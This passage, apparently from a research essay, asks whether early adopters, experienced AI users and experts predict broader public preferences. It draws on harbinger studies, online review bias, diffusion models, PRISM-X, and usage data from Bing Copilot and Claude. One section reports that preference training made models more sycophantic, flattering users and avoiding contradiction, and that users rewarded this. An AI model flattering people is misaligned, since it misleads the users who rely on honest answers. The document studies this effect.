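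The method is useful for forecasting but far from reliable. The researchers fitted their model to 60 percent of the second set of products and predicted whether the rest would fail. Guessing that every product would fail would have been right 54.1 percent of the time. Using total sales raised the accuracy to 55.0 percent, and knowing which groups had bought the product raised it to 61.4 percent. Even that figure is somewhat too high, because the model used the outcomes of earlier products before a manager could have known them.

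Repeat purchases made the warning stronger. Marketers usually regard them as better evidence of success than first purchases, since a shopper may try something once because it is on offer. But someone who buys an unpopular drink three times evidently likes it, which is clearer evidence of unusual taste. When the researchers classified customers by the products they had bought at least once, each early sale to a harbinger lowered a new product's chance of survival by 1.4 points. The drop was 2.2 points when they counted only products bought at least twice, and 3.8 points when they counted only those bought at least three times. The customers who gave the worst signal were therefore satisfied and knew the products well, so more experience with a product doesn't make a person's taste more typical.

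During the first period, the harbingers made about 76 purchases each, compared with 74 for other classified customers, and on average they bought new products only a week sooner. But they bought more of the existing products that few other people bought. The most obscure items made up a 12 percent larger share of purchases in the group with the highest flop affinity than in the group with the lowest. Early sales to people who bought such items also predicted failure. This supports the explanation that harbingers have unusual tastes, though Anderson and colleagues accept that their data can't establish the cause or show where the tastes come from.

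The pattern held under many changes to the analysis, including when the researchers used only five weeks of early sales and when they classified customers on some product categories and tested them on others. It was weaker, but still present, when they used customers from a different part of the country.

Four years later, *The Surprising Breadth of Harbingers of Failure*, by Simester, Tucker and Yang, extended the result from shoppers to postcodes. New products were more likely to fail if households in certain "harbinger" postcodes bought them. According to the American Marketing Association's *Where Your Customers Live Can Predict Product Success*, postcodes that were harbingers at a mass-market retailer were also harbingers at a clothing retailer. Their residents were less likely to donate to the most popular political candidates and more likely to donate to candidates who lost. House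 prices there also rose more slowly than in neighbouring postcodes. Data on households that moved suggested that this pattern arose more because people with similar tastes chose to live in the same places than because neighbours influenced one another.

The donations are closer to norms than buying shampoo is, because a candidate stands for rules that would apply to everybody. They suggest that unusual preferences may extend beyond shopping. But the people in a postcode who bought the failed products may not be the people who gave to losing candidates, and a donor may support a candidate they expect to lose. The study is not evidence that a person's grocery purchases predict their views on how an AI agent should behave.

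### Fans write the first reviews

Early enthusiasm can also mislead when a product succeeds, because the people who like it most tend to buy it first. Li and Hitt (2007), in *Self Selection and Information Role of Online Product Reviews*, describe the value of a product to a buyer as

U = x + τq − price

Here x is how much the buyer likes what is visible before the purchase, such as a book's author, and q is how good the buyer finds what becomes clear only afterwards, such as the writing. τ is the weight of q relative to x. People with a high x buy early. The first ratings will be too high for the general public if these buyers also tend to have a high q, as fans of an author probably do, and too low if they tend to have a low q. Li and Hitt suggest that early buyers of computer games may forgive defects, while early buyers of some commercial software may be unusually bothered by them.

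They tested the idea on 2,203 hardback books and about 135,000 reviews from Amazon. Average ratings fell over time for 71 percent of the books, rose for 18 percent and showed no clear trend for the other 11 percent. Across all the books, the average rating T weeks after release was roughly

3.89 + 0.42·e^(−0.156T)

A typical book started at about 4.3 stars, and after four and a half weeks its rating had fallen halfway to its long-run level. Ratings were more likely to fall for authors who had published more books and so probably had more fans. Leaving out each book's first five reviews, which might have come from the author's friends or the publisher, made almost no difference.

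Buyers could avoid harm by allowing for this bias, but Li and Hitt found two signs that they don't fully do so. First, the average rating for 427 books fell below its long-run level before recovering, probably because inflated ratings attracted readers who didn't share the fans' taste and then wrote disappointed reviews. Second, a temporary excess of 0.23 stars went with 12 percent higher sales, about the increase expected from cutting the price of a $17.24 book by $4.71.

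Li and Hitt had to estimate sales from Amazon's rankings, and a burst of publicity could raise ratings and sales together. They still found a link between ratings and sales when they compared each book only with itself. They also accept that people's reasons for posting reviews may change over time, which could explain part of the decline in ratings.

The book fans made a milder error than the harbingers. Their enthusiasm overstated how much other readers would like a book, but it didn't imply that other readers would dislike it. In the terms used earlier, they got the level wrong. Correcting this by subtracting 0.4 stars from every new book's rating would make the forecast worse for the 18 percent of books whose ratings later rose. To correct the level, a forecaster has to know in which direction the early group differs from everyone else on each item.

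### A dip in sales without a change in taste

Sales can also stall after a strong start even when everyone in the market will eventually buy the product. Van den Bulte and Joshi (2006), in *New Product Diffusion with Influentials and Imitators*, show how with a model of two segments. Influentials keep in touch with new developments, and imitators take their cue from people who have already adopted. The rates at which the two segments adopt are

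h₁(t) = p₁ + q₁F₁(t)

h₂(t) = p₂ + q₂[wF₁(t) + (1 − w)F₂(t)]

The subscript 1 stands for influentials and 2 for imitators. F(t) is the share of a segment that has adopted by time t, and h(t) is the rate at which its remaining members adopt. The number p measures the tendency to adopt regardless of what others do, and q measures the strength of imitation. The weight w, between 0 and 1, is how much imitators care about influentials' choices relative to other imitators' choices. Nothing the imitators do affects the influentials.

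If influentials make up a share θ of all eventual adopters, new adoptions at time t, as a share of the eventual market, are

f(t) = θh₁(t)[1 − F₁(t)] + (1 − θ)h₂(t)[1 − F₂(t)]

In one of Van den Bulte and Joshi's examples, 15 percent of eventual adopters are influentials (θ = 0.15). The influentials ignore one another (q₁ = 0) and adopt at a steady rate (p₁ = 0.25). Imitators adopt only after others have (p₂ = 0). They imitate fairly strongly (q₂ = 0.4) but give influentials a weight of only 1 percent (w = 0.01).

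Sales begin at 0.15 × 0.25, or 3.75 percent of the eventual market per period, all to influentials. They then shrink because fewer influentials are left to buy. Imitators hardly respond, since they mainly copy other imitators, almost none of whom have adopted. In a numerical solution of the equations, sales fall to about 1.9 percent after four or five periods. Imitation then picks up, and sales peak at about 8.7 percent around period 14. If influentials also copy one another (q₁ above zero), their purchases can rise to a separate early peak before the dip.

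The dip comes from the weak link between the segments. When q₁ and p₂ are zero, sales fall immediately after launch if

w < θp₁ / [(1 − θ)q₂]

In this example the threshold is about 0.11. If imitators paid equal attention to every previous adopter, w would be 0.15 and sales would rise from the start.

In this model, neither customers' tastes nor the product changes, so a dip is poor evidence that later customers want something different from early ones. Van den Bulte and Joshi conclude that a company in a dip doesn't always need to redesign its product, although it does if the two segments have different requirements. Steady growth is equally poor evidence that early and later customers want the same thing, because people may adopt a useful product while disliking some of its defaults.

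Van den Bulte and Joshi fitted the model to 33 data sets, including sales of music CDs, hospitals' purchases of scanners, and doctors' adoption of the antibiotic tetracycline. Where they had reason to expect two segments, it fitted better than three standard models. But another model, in which people differ by degrees, fitted about as well, so the results don't show that markets divide into two segments. The tetracycline data also show why independence shouldn't be confused with adopting early. A quarter of the doctors had not adopted the drug by month 11, and according to the fitted model they were all independents, because the imitators had already adopted it.

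### Moore's chasm and the evidence for it

The popular version of this idea is the "chasm" in Geoffrey Moore's *Crossing the Chasm* (1991). Moore argued that technology enthusiasts and visionaries buy early for reasons that don't persuade the cautious mainstream, so a product can do well with the first group and never reach the second. Moore was a marketing consultant and supported the argument mainly with cases from the technology industry, and researchers later tested it statistically. Van den Bulte and Joshi found Moore unclear about who influences whom. In a later book, Moore advises companies to satisfy visionaries so they can serve as references for mainstream buyers, but on the next page he writes that visionaries make poor references.

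In *Riding the Saddle* (2002), Goldenberg, Libai and Muller looked for dips in US sales of 32 consumer electronics products. They called a dip a saddle if sales fell well below an early peak for at least two years and later exceeded that peak. Between a third and a half of the products had a saddle, depending on whether the fall had to reach 20 percent or only 10. The average saddle was 32 percent deep and lasted five years. In their computer simulations, more than half of new products had a saddle when communication between the early and main markets was weak, but fewer than 5 percent did when it was nearly as strong as communication within each market.

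*Blazing Saddles*, a later paper by the same team (Goldenberg, Libai and colleagues, 2006), found clear dips in six of seven product categories. This explanation, modeled as a partial break in communication, fit four of them reasonably well, though not perfectly.

Dips can also have other causes. In *Getting a Grip on the Saddle*, Chandrasekaran and Tellis studied ten household products in up to 19 countries. A dip began in 148 of 156 cases, and 120 of those had recovered by the end of the data. For kitchen and laundry appliances, dips tended to begin during recessions and periods of important new patents, and the study found no sign of a chasm. For DVD players, personal computers, video recorders and video cameras, dips were also linked to patents but not to recessions, and the study found support for a chasm.

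That support is indirect. Dips in sales are common, but the evidence that a gulf between early and mainstream buyers causes them is much weaker. Chandrasekaran and Tellis had no data on who was buying or whom those buyers listened to. They inferred a chasm because sales of a given product tended to dip at similar levels of ownership in different countries, a pattern that could have other explanations. The dips in the electronic products also began later than Moore's chasm, when an average of 26 percent of households owned the product. Moore placed the chasm after the early adopters, who together with the innovators make up only the first 16 percent of buyers in Rogers's scheme.

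### Why lead users gave a better signal

Anderson and colleagues describe harbingers as essentially the opposite of lead users. Both groups have unusual preferences, but Urban and von Hippel selected lead users for being ahead on a trend, while Anderson and colleagues selected harbingers for having bought products that flopped, whatever their needs. If a shopper likes an unpopular lemonade, we have no reason to expect others to like it later. An engineer could be a lead user at work and a harbinger in the supermarket.

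The studies also measured different things. The circuit-board and 3M studies relied on stated choices and sales forecasts, while the harbinger study recorded which products stayed on sale. Staying on sale is stronger evidence of what the market wanted, but the three-year rule can't distinguish a product that nobody will ever want from one that arrives ten years too soon. A lead user who bought a product that was too early would look like a harbinger. This probably matters little for hair mousse, but it could matter for a technology changing as fast as AI agents.

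Finally, Urban and von Hippel asked ordinary users to judge the lead users' design. The convenience-store chain could have made a similar check from its own records. Early purchases by customers who had bought fewer than two new products in the first set were good predictors of which products in the second set would survive. Each such purchase raised a product's chance of survival by about one percentage point. When people who seldom try new things do try one, their choice may be more informative than an enthusiast's.

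### What carries over to norms

The harbinger study and the book ratings both measured private taste. Someone who buys a snack is not proposing that everyone eat it, and a person with unusual taste in shampoo may have ordinary views on whether an AI agent should ask before spending money.

Norms and snacks also fail for different reasons. A snack with narrow appeal fails because it takes up shelf space that something else could use. An AI company can offer an unpopular rule as an optional setting at little cost, so narrow appeal is a problem mainly when the rule becomes everyone's default or can't be changed. Users may also put up with a default they dislike because the rest of the product is useful, so a norm's survival is weaker evidence that people want it than a snack's survival is.

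The reason for caution does carry over. A group's approval of a rule is a good sign only if the group tends to approve of rules that others will also accept, and strong or lasting approval can't establish that. The composition effect can therefore reverse the meaning of feedback as well as exaggerate it.

Neither harbinger study tested the result on software or AI. MIT Sloan's *What is a harbinger of failure?* mentions early buyers of Google Glass and Amazon's Fire Phone, but only as illustrations. Anderson and colleagues wanted to see the result repeated with other companies and kinds of product, because all their data came from one retailer.

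An AI company could run a version of the test on optional features. It would identify users who had often switched on features that later proved unpopular, then check whether their early use of new features predicted that those features would fail. That would still test only product taste. To test norms, the company would have to ask users about proposed rules now and check in a few years which ones the wider population endorsed.

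Harbingers are harder to identify for norms than for snacks because there are far fewer norms. Suppose the company asked 10,000 users about ten rules and used five of them to find harbingers. If everyone answered at random, about 310 people would be wrong about all five. They would look like perfect harbingers, but their answers about the other five rules would predict nothing.

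## Whether experience changes what people want from AI

Early users differ from later ones in both experience and taste, but later users can gain experience. If experience leads everyone to want the same things, then what experienced users want now predicts what newcomers will come to want. But experienced users may have wanted different things from the start, in which case their views show only what people like them want.

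A researcher can't tell from a single survey whether experience changed what users want from AI or whether they wanted the same things from the start, so the researcher also needs to know what experienced users wanted when they began. Experience could also make people's preferences diverge. Programmers might come to want fewer questions from AI while carers come to want more, and then no single group of experienced users would be a guide to what everyone else will want.

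### Acquired tastes

Some tastes do seem to develop with practice. McAuley and Leskovec (2013), in *From Amateurs to Connoisseurs*, analysed about 15 million online ratings of beer, wine, food and films. They started from a standard formula for predicting how a user u will rate an item i:

rating = α + β_u + β_i + γ_u · γ_i

Here α is a baseline for all ratings, β_u is how generous the user is, β_i is how much people generally like the item, and the last term measures how well the item suits the user's taste. McAuley and Leskovec let every term take a different value at each of five levels of experience. For each user, their program assigned each rating the level that fit it best, provided the user's level never fell. Some people rose quickly, some never reached the top, and some were at the top from their first review.

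On people's most recent ratings, this model's squared error was on average 14 percent lower than that of a model with no change over time, and 10 percent lower than that of a model in which the whole community's tastes changed together. The gain depended on learning each person's own pace. A version that moved every user up at fixed intervals did slightly worse than the community-wide model. Time since a person's first review is therefore a poor measure of how far their taste has developed, and time since signing up for a chatbot may be no better.

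The clearest acquired taste was for hops, which make beer bitter. Users at the top level rated almost all strong, hoppy ales higher than beginners did and almost all lagers lower, by as much as half a star. But the two groups had much the same favourites, and McAuley and Leskovec found essentially no products that one group liked and the other disliked. Experts held the shared opinion more strongly, so their ratings would have predicted how beers ranked well, but the scores themselves less well.

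The model doesn't show that everyone who keeps drinking beer ends up loving India Pale Ale. It assumes that all users who change pass through the same levels in the same order, so it can't test whether they do. McAuley and Leskovec also say that "experience" is only their interpretation of the levels, and someone who starts at the highest level may be a different kind of drinker.

Users who later left the beer, wine and other review sites started at about the same level as those who stayed but advanced more slowly. The veterans on these sites are therefore disproportionately people whose taste developed, and a newcomer who will quit after twenty reviews is not on the way to becoming like them.

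### The same people two years later

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly testing whether experience changes what people want from AI. In late 2023, PRISM, an earlier project, asked 1,500 people to describe in a few sentences how an AI model should behave. In September 2025, 530 of them, from 52 countries, took part again. Their use of AI had changed a great deal.

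| Share of the 530 returning participants | 2023 (%) | 2025 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Used AI language models daily | 5.3 | 32.3 |
| Had never used one | 19.4 | 2.1 |
| Called themselves "very familiar" with them | 25.3 | 49.4 |
| Asked for personalised guidance in their statement | 42.2 | 49.8 |

Kirk and colleagues showed each participant their own statement from 2023, and 92.0 percent agreed or strongly agreed that it still represented their preferences. Participants could then edit it, and 46.8 percent did, changing 121 characters on average. The researchers used a language model to extract topics from the old and new statements, then sorted the topics into 20 groups, such as honesty, citing sources, presenting several viewpoints and avoiding profanity. Only the wish for personalised guidance became significantly more common.

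If practice strongly changed what people want from AI in general, a sixfold rise in daily use should have had a larger effect. But the test made agreement easy, because participants saw their old statements before they answered and had already spent most of an hour on the experiment. A stricter test would have asked them to write a new statement first and then compared the two. Agreement also didn't rule out change, since at least 39 percent of participants both endorsed their old statement and edited it.

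Only the 248 people who edited the text could have contributed to the change in topics, so the net increase of about 40 people asking for personalised guidance must have come from them. That is a noticeable shift, equal to roughly one in six of those who made edits.

The statements were also broad, so someone could ask for honesty and respect in both years while changing their mind about whether an AI should answer a question about drug doses. Some edits added exceptions to an absolute rule or made a rule depend on the situation. A count of topics can miss such changes because "never swear" and "never swear unless I do", for example, are both about swearing.

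People increasingly want personalised guidance from AI, but they find some ways for it to learn about them more acceptable than others. Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate the acceptability of six such methods from 0 to 100. Methods that relied on users' written instructions or ratings averaged 74, while those that drew on things like demographic details, chat history, psychological traits or facial expressions averaged 52. A developer who knew only that people want more personal help could easily build something they would object to.

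*Living with AI Companions* (2026) describes a panel of people who used the chatbot service Character.AI. After about a year, 439 of the 1,182 participants returned, including 108 who had stopped using chatbots. Those who returned were slightly older than the original group but similar in gender and education. People who had turned against AI may still have ignored the invitation, and matching demographics wouldn't reveal that. The researchers kept the 108 former users in the analysis and statistically corrected for the participants who never came back. A company that studied only its current users would have missed both groups.

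The most informative people in PRISM-X are the roughly 103 who had never used a language model in 2023, because they most resemble later users. Kirk and colleagues give no separate figures for them, but only 42 of all 530 participants failed to endorse their own statement. Even if all 42 were in this group, 61 of the 103, or about 59 percent, would still have endorsed theirs. They have released data that link each person's answers in the two years, so another researcher could find the actual number.

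PRISM-X had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of practice with AI from the effects of other events over the two years. Participants described how a chatbot should talk. The original question gave professional assistance and storytelling as examples and didn't cover agents that spend money or send messages.

### The same people still reward flattery

PRISM-X tested what people like as well as what they endorse. Kirk and colleagues used the participants' ratings from 2023 to train two versions of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. One learned from everyone's pooled ratings, and the other also learned to adapt to each person. In 2025, participants talked to both versions and the original model without knowing which was which.

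On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the version trained on pooled ratings 4.3 points higher than the original, and the individually adapted version 5.8 points higher. Ratings from 2023 therefore still helped predict what the same people would like two years later, although part of the advantage came from longer answers.

Preference training also made the models more sycophantic, meaning that they agreed too readily, flattered users and avoided contradicting them. Another language model scored the conversations for sycophancy from 1 to 10, and the trained versions scored 0.50 points higher. Each extra point went with a rating about 2.25 points higher, after adjusting for the length of the answers and three other traits. Multiplying the two gives about 1.1 points, so sycophancy could account for a modest part of the trained models' advantage. How specific the answers were probably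 mattered more. These links to ratings are correlations, because the researchers didn't vary sycophancy on its own.

People wrote about honesty and factual accuracy, among other topics, in their statements, but the same group gave higher ratings to models that flattered them in conversation. They weren't beginners, since nearly a third of them used AI every day. Their preference for flattery remained after two years of practice, though Kirk and colleagues didn't measure whether it had weakened since 2023. A developer who trains a model on experienced users' ratings can't assume that those ratings match the users' principles.

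### Attitudes that move within days

Other attitudes to AI can change quickly. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes a day, five days in a row. Afterwards, participants found it more acceptable for people to seek advice, care and friendship from chatbots and to tell them intimate things. Acceptance of sharing intimate information rose most, by 0.74 points on the rating scale, and acceptance of seeking advice rose least, by 0.17.

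These norms are about what people may do with AI rather than how the AI should behave. The study came closest to measuring views on the AI's behaviour by asking participants each day how appropriate the chatbot's replies were. Those ratings stayed flat, even though participants found the chatbot more competent and useful over time and felt closer to it.

Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so part of the change may have come from answering the same questions twice. But Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned people to a chatbot that kept no information between sessions, one that remembered earlier conversations, or one that had a profile of the user from a survey. People who used either of the personalised chatbots ended up less accepting of seeking advice from AI than people who used the non-personalised one, by 0.22 and 0.15 points. These comparisons were exploratory, but they suggest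 that how experience changes people's views depends on which chatbot they use, so early users of one design may be a poor guide to what later users of another will want.

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which people recalled an emotional event and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to talk to one or the other for five minutes, regardless of their choice. When asked which they would choose next time, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a human.

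The group sizes that Shi and colleagues report imply that about 68 percent of the people assigned to an AI had preferred AI beforehand, as had about 62 percent of those assigned to a human. Preference for AI hardly changed in the first group after five minutes with the AI, but fell by about 17 points in the second. Most of the gap between the groups therefore came from people trying a human. Heavy AI users may prefer AI partly because they haven't tried anything else in a long time.

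Shi and colleagues also worked with OpenAI on a study in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. Preferences shifted towards AI only when the conversations became personal. The amount someone has used AI is therefore an incomplete measure of their experience, because a person who has spent a thousand hours debugging code with a chatbot may have little experience of asking it for comfort.

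### Habits that barely change

Company records can follow far more people than surveys can, but they show what people do, not what they think an AI should do. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, examined the conversations of 11,905 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. To sample probable newcomers, they excluded anyone who had used it in the previous three months. They then selected about 250 people for each number of active days, from one to 50 or more, so that the sample included enough heavy users to study.

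Heavy users, those with the most active days, wrote longer sentences, held more conversations a day and used AI for more professional and creative work. Hicke and Tomlinson compared the first quarter of each person's active days with the last. Heavy users differed from everyone else from the start and changed little, which is evidence against the idea that people become heavy users by learning. Over time, individuals' sentences became 6 to 10 percent longer, and the share of tasks they completed rose by 0 to 2 percent.

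Over the same six months, the whole population changed about three times as much as individuals did, and differences between activity levels were about ten times as large as the changes within individuals. Across the population, for example, simple factual lookups fell from 62 to 49 percent of conversations, while requests to write text rose from 6 to 12 percent. Newcomers drove these trends. Hicke and Tomlinson found that among people active for one to four days, those who arrived later already behaved in the way the population was moving.

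Over time, the number of different purposes and subjects in individual users' conversations with the chatbot fell by roughly 10 to 30 percent. A company looking only at the totals could easily have concluded instead that its users were learning to do more with it.

The comparison could miss learning in the first few sessions, when habits may form, because the first quarter covers ten days for someone with 40 active days. Averages can also hide individual changes in opposite directions. Bing Copilot was closely tied to a search engine, and a product that changes more over time might change its users more.

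Hicke and Tomlinson also analysed WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing what they wrote. Researchers use WildChat to train models and build tests. Hicke and Tomlinson compared it with Bing Copilot using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical.

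| Distance between WildChat users and | By purpose | By subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bing Copilot's least active users | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Bing Copilot's most active users | 0.26 | 0.19 |

WildChat users resemble Bing Copilot's heavy users more than its light users, although they differ from the heavy users too. Even among the least active users, programming made up 14.5 percent of conversations in WildChat and 5.1 percent in Bing Copilot, while creative writing made up 21.6 percent and 3.5 percent. If habits are as stable as they appear, most people will not come to use AI the way WildChat users do, and a model trained on WildChat will remain better suited to a minority.

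### Success and the people who leave

Anthropic's *Learning curves* seems to offer stronger evidence that users learn from experience. In it, longer-standing users of Claude had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher than newer users. They also made harder requests, which took almost one more year of schooling to understand for each additional year since sign-up. Anthropic suggests that people may be learning by doing, though the early users may have been like this from the start.

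The same gap could appear if less successful users leave. Suppose 100 people sign up, and 60 of them have successful conversations 80 percent of the time while the other 40 succeed 60 percent of the time. The average is 72 percent. If 30 of the less successful users give up within six months, the average among those who remain rises to 77 percent, although nobody has improved. A 30 percent departure rate isn't extreme, given that a quarter of the returning participants in the Character.AI panel had stopped using chatbots within about a year.

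Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual users changed only slightly, which is a reason to suspect that much of Anthropic's gap comes from who joins and who stays. This finding isn't decisive, because the study's measure of task completion was weak. Two human judges agreed on only 62 percent of a sample, and a conversation could count as incomplete because the user had only said "Hi." Claude in 2026 is also much more capable than Bing Copilot in 2024, so its users may have more to learn.

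People can use AI well and still want different norms. On Claude's chat service, longer-standing users were less likely than newer ones to hand over a whole task and more likely to work through it with the model. On Anthropic's coding agent, experienced users grant more autonomy. An accountant who has learned to check each step of a forecast and a programmer who has learned to let the agent work on its own may both be using AI well, but they would give a developer opposite advice about when an agent should check with the user.

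### How large the experience effect looks

Only one of these studies measured norms of model behaviour directly.

| Study | What it measured | Time over which it followed people | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kirk and colleagues | Broad norms of AI behaviour | About 22 months | None without practice |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Norms about people's use of AI | Five days | Users of different chatbots |
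| Shi and colleagues, experiments | Choice between an AI and a human | One conversation | People who talked to a human |
| Hicke and Tomlinson | Habits | Up to six months | Other users and the whole population |
| Anthropic | Success | Not followed | Newer users |

Experience seems to have little effect on broad norms and everyday habits. On Bing Copilot, most of the difference between heavy and light users existed from the beginning, so developers shouldn't assume that today's light users will come to resemble heavy users as they gain experience. The evidence on norms is thinner, but it also suggests a small effect. PRISM-X shows that individuals were fairly consistent over time, which is compatible with deep disagreement between them. If two groups disagreed in 2023 about how an AI should behave and few people in either group have changed their minds, the groups probably still disagree.

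The habits of early heavy users can predict later norms even when nobody learns anything from experience. Bing Copilot's users as a whole moved towards the habits of its heavy users because people who joined later had different habits from those who joined earlier. A forecast based on heavy users in April 2024 would therefore have got the direction right. Newcomers can also move a population away from the habits of heavy users. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the average US wage for the kinds of work people did on Claude's chat service fell from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour, partly because newcomers asked more everyday questions and partly because coding moved to other Anthropic products. A forecaster would have needed to know who was about to join to predict either change.

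Experience could have a larger effect on norms about agents, because using an agent gives people evidence about its reliability that they can't get from a chat. It is most likely to matter for norms about giving agents access to money, but its effect there is the least known, because none of these studies followed people from before they first gave an agent that access.

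## Where heavy users, experts and the public disagree about AI behaviour

If using AI changes people's views about it only a little, many of today's disagreements will last, and developers need to know who disagrees about what. A survey that finds programmers less worried than pensioners doesn't show whether use changes views, because the difference may reflect use, knowledge or age. The size of the gap also depends on the norm, and some norms protect people who don't use AI and so wouldn't appear in a survey of users.

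### What people ask of a chatbot

The broadest evidence comes from the 1,500 statements that PRISM's participants wrote in 2023. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) recorded which of about 50 values each participant requested or rejected. Truthfulness was the most popular, at 49 percent, and no other value reached 25 percent.

Among people who explained what they meant by truthfulness, some wanted reliable sources or expert consensus, some wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves, and some wanted answers that might be unpopular or politically incorrect. A model that sticks to expert consensus on vaccines would please some people who asked for the truth and annoy others.

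Two features divided people more openly: guardrails, meaning limits on what a model will say or help with, and a human-like manner.

| Feature | People who mentioned it | For (%) | Mixed (%) | Against (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guardrails | 162 | 65 | 11 | 23 |
| Human-like manner | 229 | 57 | 10 | 33 |

Opponents of guardrails tended to call them censorship, while people with mixed feelings about them complained of mistakes, such as a model flagging fiction they had written. Some people wanted a model to show empathy even though they knew it would be false, and others found a human-like manner creepy. Users can feel strongly about a model's manner, as they showed by protesting when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o.

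These percentages cover only people who mentioned guardrails. Almost nine in ten did not, perhaps because they took guardrails for granted or never ran into one.

People also agreed more about goals than about how to achieve them. 319 people wanted AI to keep people safe from harm and nobody opposed that, but 38 opposed guardrails. A developer who asks users whether models should be safe will find agreement, but the same users may disagree about which requests models should refuse.

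Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that gender, education and region predicted what people requested most consistently, while familiarity with AI predicted it only occasionally. Men were about 12 points less likely than others to ask for kindness or support. People with a graduate or professional degree were about 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness and roughly 10 points less likely to ask for politeness.

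Familiarity with language models seemed to matter mainly for views on guardrails. Among people who mentioned guardrails, those who called themselves "very familiar" with language models were about 23 points less likely to be in favour, after adjusting for other characteristics. How often people used AI made no clear difference. If this is right, the pressure for looser limits comes from people who feel familiar with the technology, who may not be the people who use it most.

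The result is fragile, however, because the margin of error runs from 1 to 44 points. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe the analysis as exploratory, and they ran more than a dozen regressions, so about one link with familiarity should appear by chance at the usual 5 percent threshold. Two people who independently classified a sample of the statements agreed only moderately. Nobody tested participants' knowledge, so "very familiar" doesn't measure expertise.

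### Ratings from a balanced sample

Developers also learn what people like from open leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare two models' answers and vote. The voters are anonymous and choose to take part, so they may not resemble the public. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, present an alternative called HUMAINE. They paid 23,404 people in the US and UK to compare 28 models in conversations on topics of their own choice. They recruited participants by age, ethnicity, politics and country, then weighted the results to match census data.

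People's rankings of AI models differed most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. If the age groups' rankings were unrelated to the overall ranking, the average difference would be about 9.3 places, so the age groups agreed more than they disagreed.

Some models' rankings varied much more with age. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it fell from second to tenth. Some of this variation may be noise, because many lower-ranked models had scores too close to tell apart.

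A leaderboard with mostly young voters would have ranked Magistral higher than older people would. But self-selected voters, like those on Chatbot Arena, can still get the top of the ranking right. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in HUMAINE and also led Chatbot Arena for much of 2025. Petrova and colleagues didn't compare the two rankings model by model, so it is unclear how much self-selection distorts the rest of the ranking.

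Developers learn little about norms from ratings of ordinary conversations, even when the sample of people is well balanced. HUMAINE's participants declared a tie 65 percent of the time when asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10 percent when asked which was better overall. The models may have been equally safe, but more than 70 percent of the conversations were requests for information, and people chatting about football or recipes seldom ask for anything a model might refuse.

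HUMAINE recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. Prolific's users are more likely than the general public to have used a language model, and census weights don't correct for this. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) used Prolific in December 2025 to survey 2,002 adults who matched the UK population in age, gender and region, and found that 92.7 percent had used a language model. The figure was 58 percent in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC, which they cite.

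Weighting by age would let a 70-year-old who uses AI every week stand in for 70-year-olds who have never tried it. Any study that balances its sample on demographics alone has the same problem, and it is worse for norms on which users and non-users disagree.

### When an agent may act without asking

The best data on permission describe what programmers do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which asks users to approve each action unless they switch to automatic approval. New users used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for people with 750 sessions.

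Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. Instead of checking each action beforehand, they seem to watch the work and stop it when something goes wrong. They may therefore want a different kind of control rather than less control.

Heavy use may explain much of this apparent experience effect. Anthropic included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and published the results in mid-February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Someone who uses the agent that often may have wanted fewer interruptions from the first week. People who disliked the agent and left are also counted only among the newer users.

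Convenience may also play a part. In Anthropic's data on agents other companies built with its models, a human was involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 percent on the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds, so some people may switch off approvals while still wanting a better way to keep control.

Claude Code users may be unhappy with the agent's work even though they rarely interrupt it. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted between 3.5 and 5.2 percent of turns, but corrected or objected to the agent's work after about 46 percent of prompts. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 percent of turns.

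Expertise is separately linked to how much the agent does on its own. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 coding sessions, each prompt from an expert led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice. Much of that gap comes from differences in the work. After adjustment for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the five-point expertise scale added 9 percent more actions, or about 41 percent from bottom to top (1.09⁴ ≈ 1.41). Experts may give instructions that take longer to carry out, so this isn't evidence that they object to the agent checking with them.

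Programmers also disagree among themselves. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that the autonomy they granted varied much more between developers than between activities. A general claim about what programmers want is therefore a poor guide to what an individual programmer wants. Wu and colleagues weren't aiming for a representative sample, and they had to discard almost two thirds of the 583 responses, many of which were duplicates or suspiciously quick.

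Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Wu and colleagues cite a survey that asked 448 Microsoft developers how much autonomy they would accept, which is closer to a norm than their approval habits are. Those with more AI experience accepted more autonomy, but so did those with more tolerance for risk. Developers accepted less on tasks where they were responsible for the outcome.

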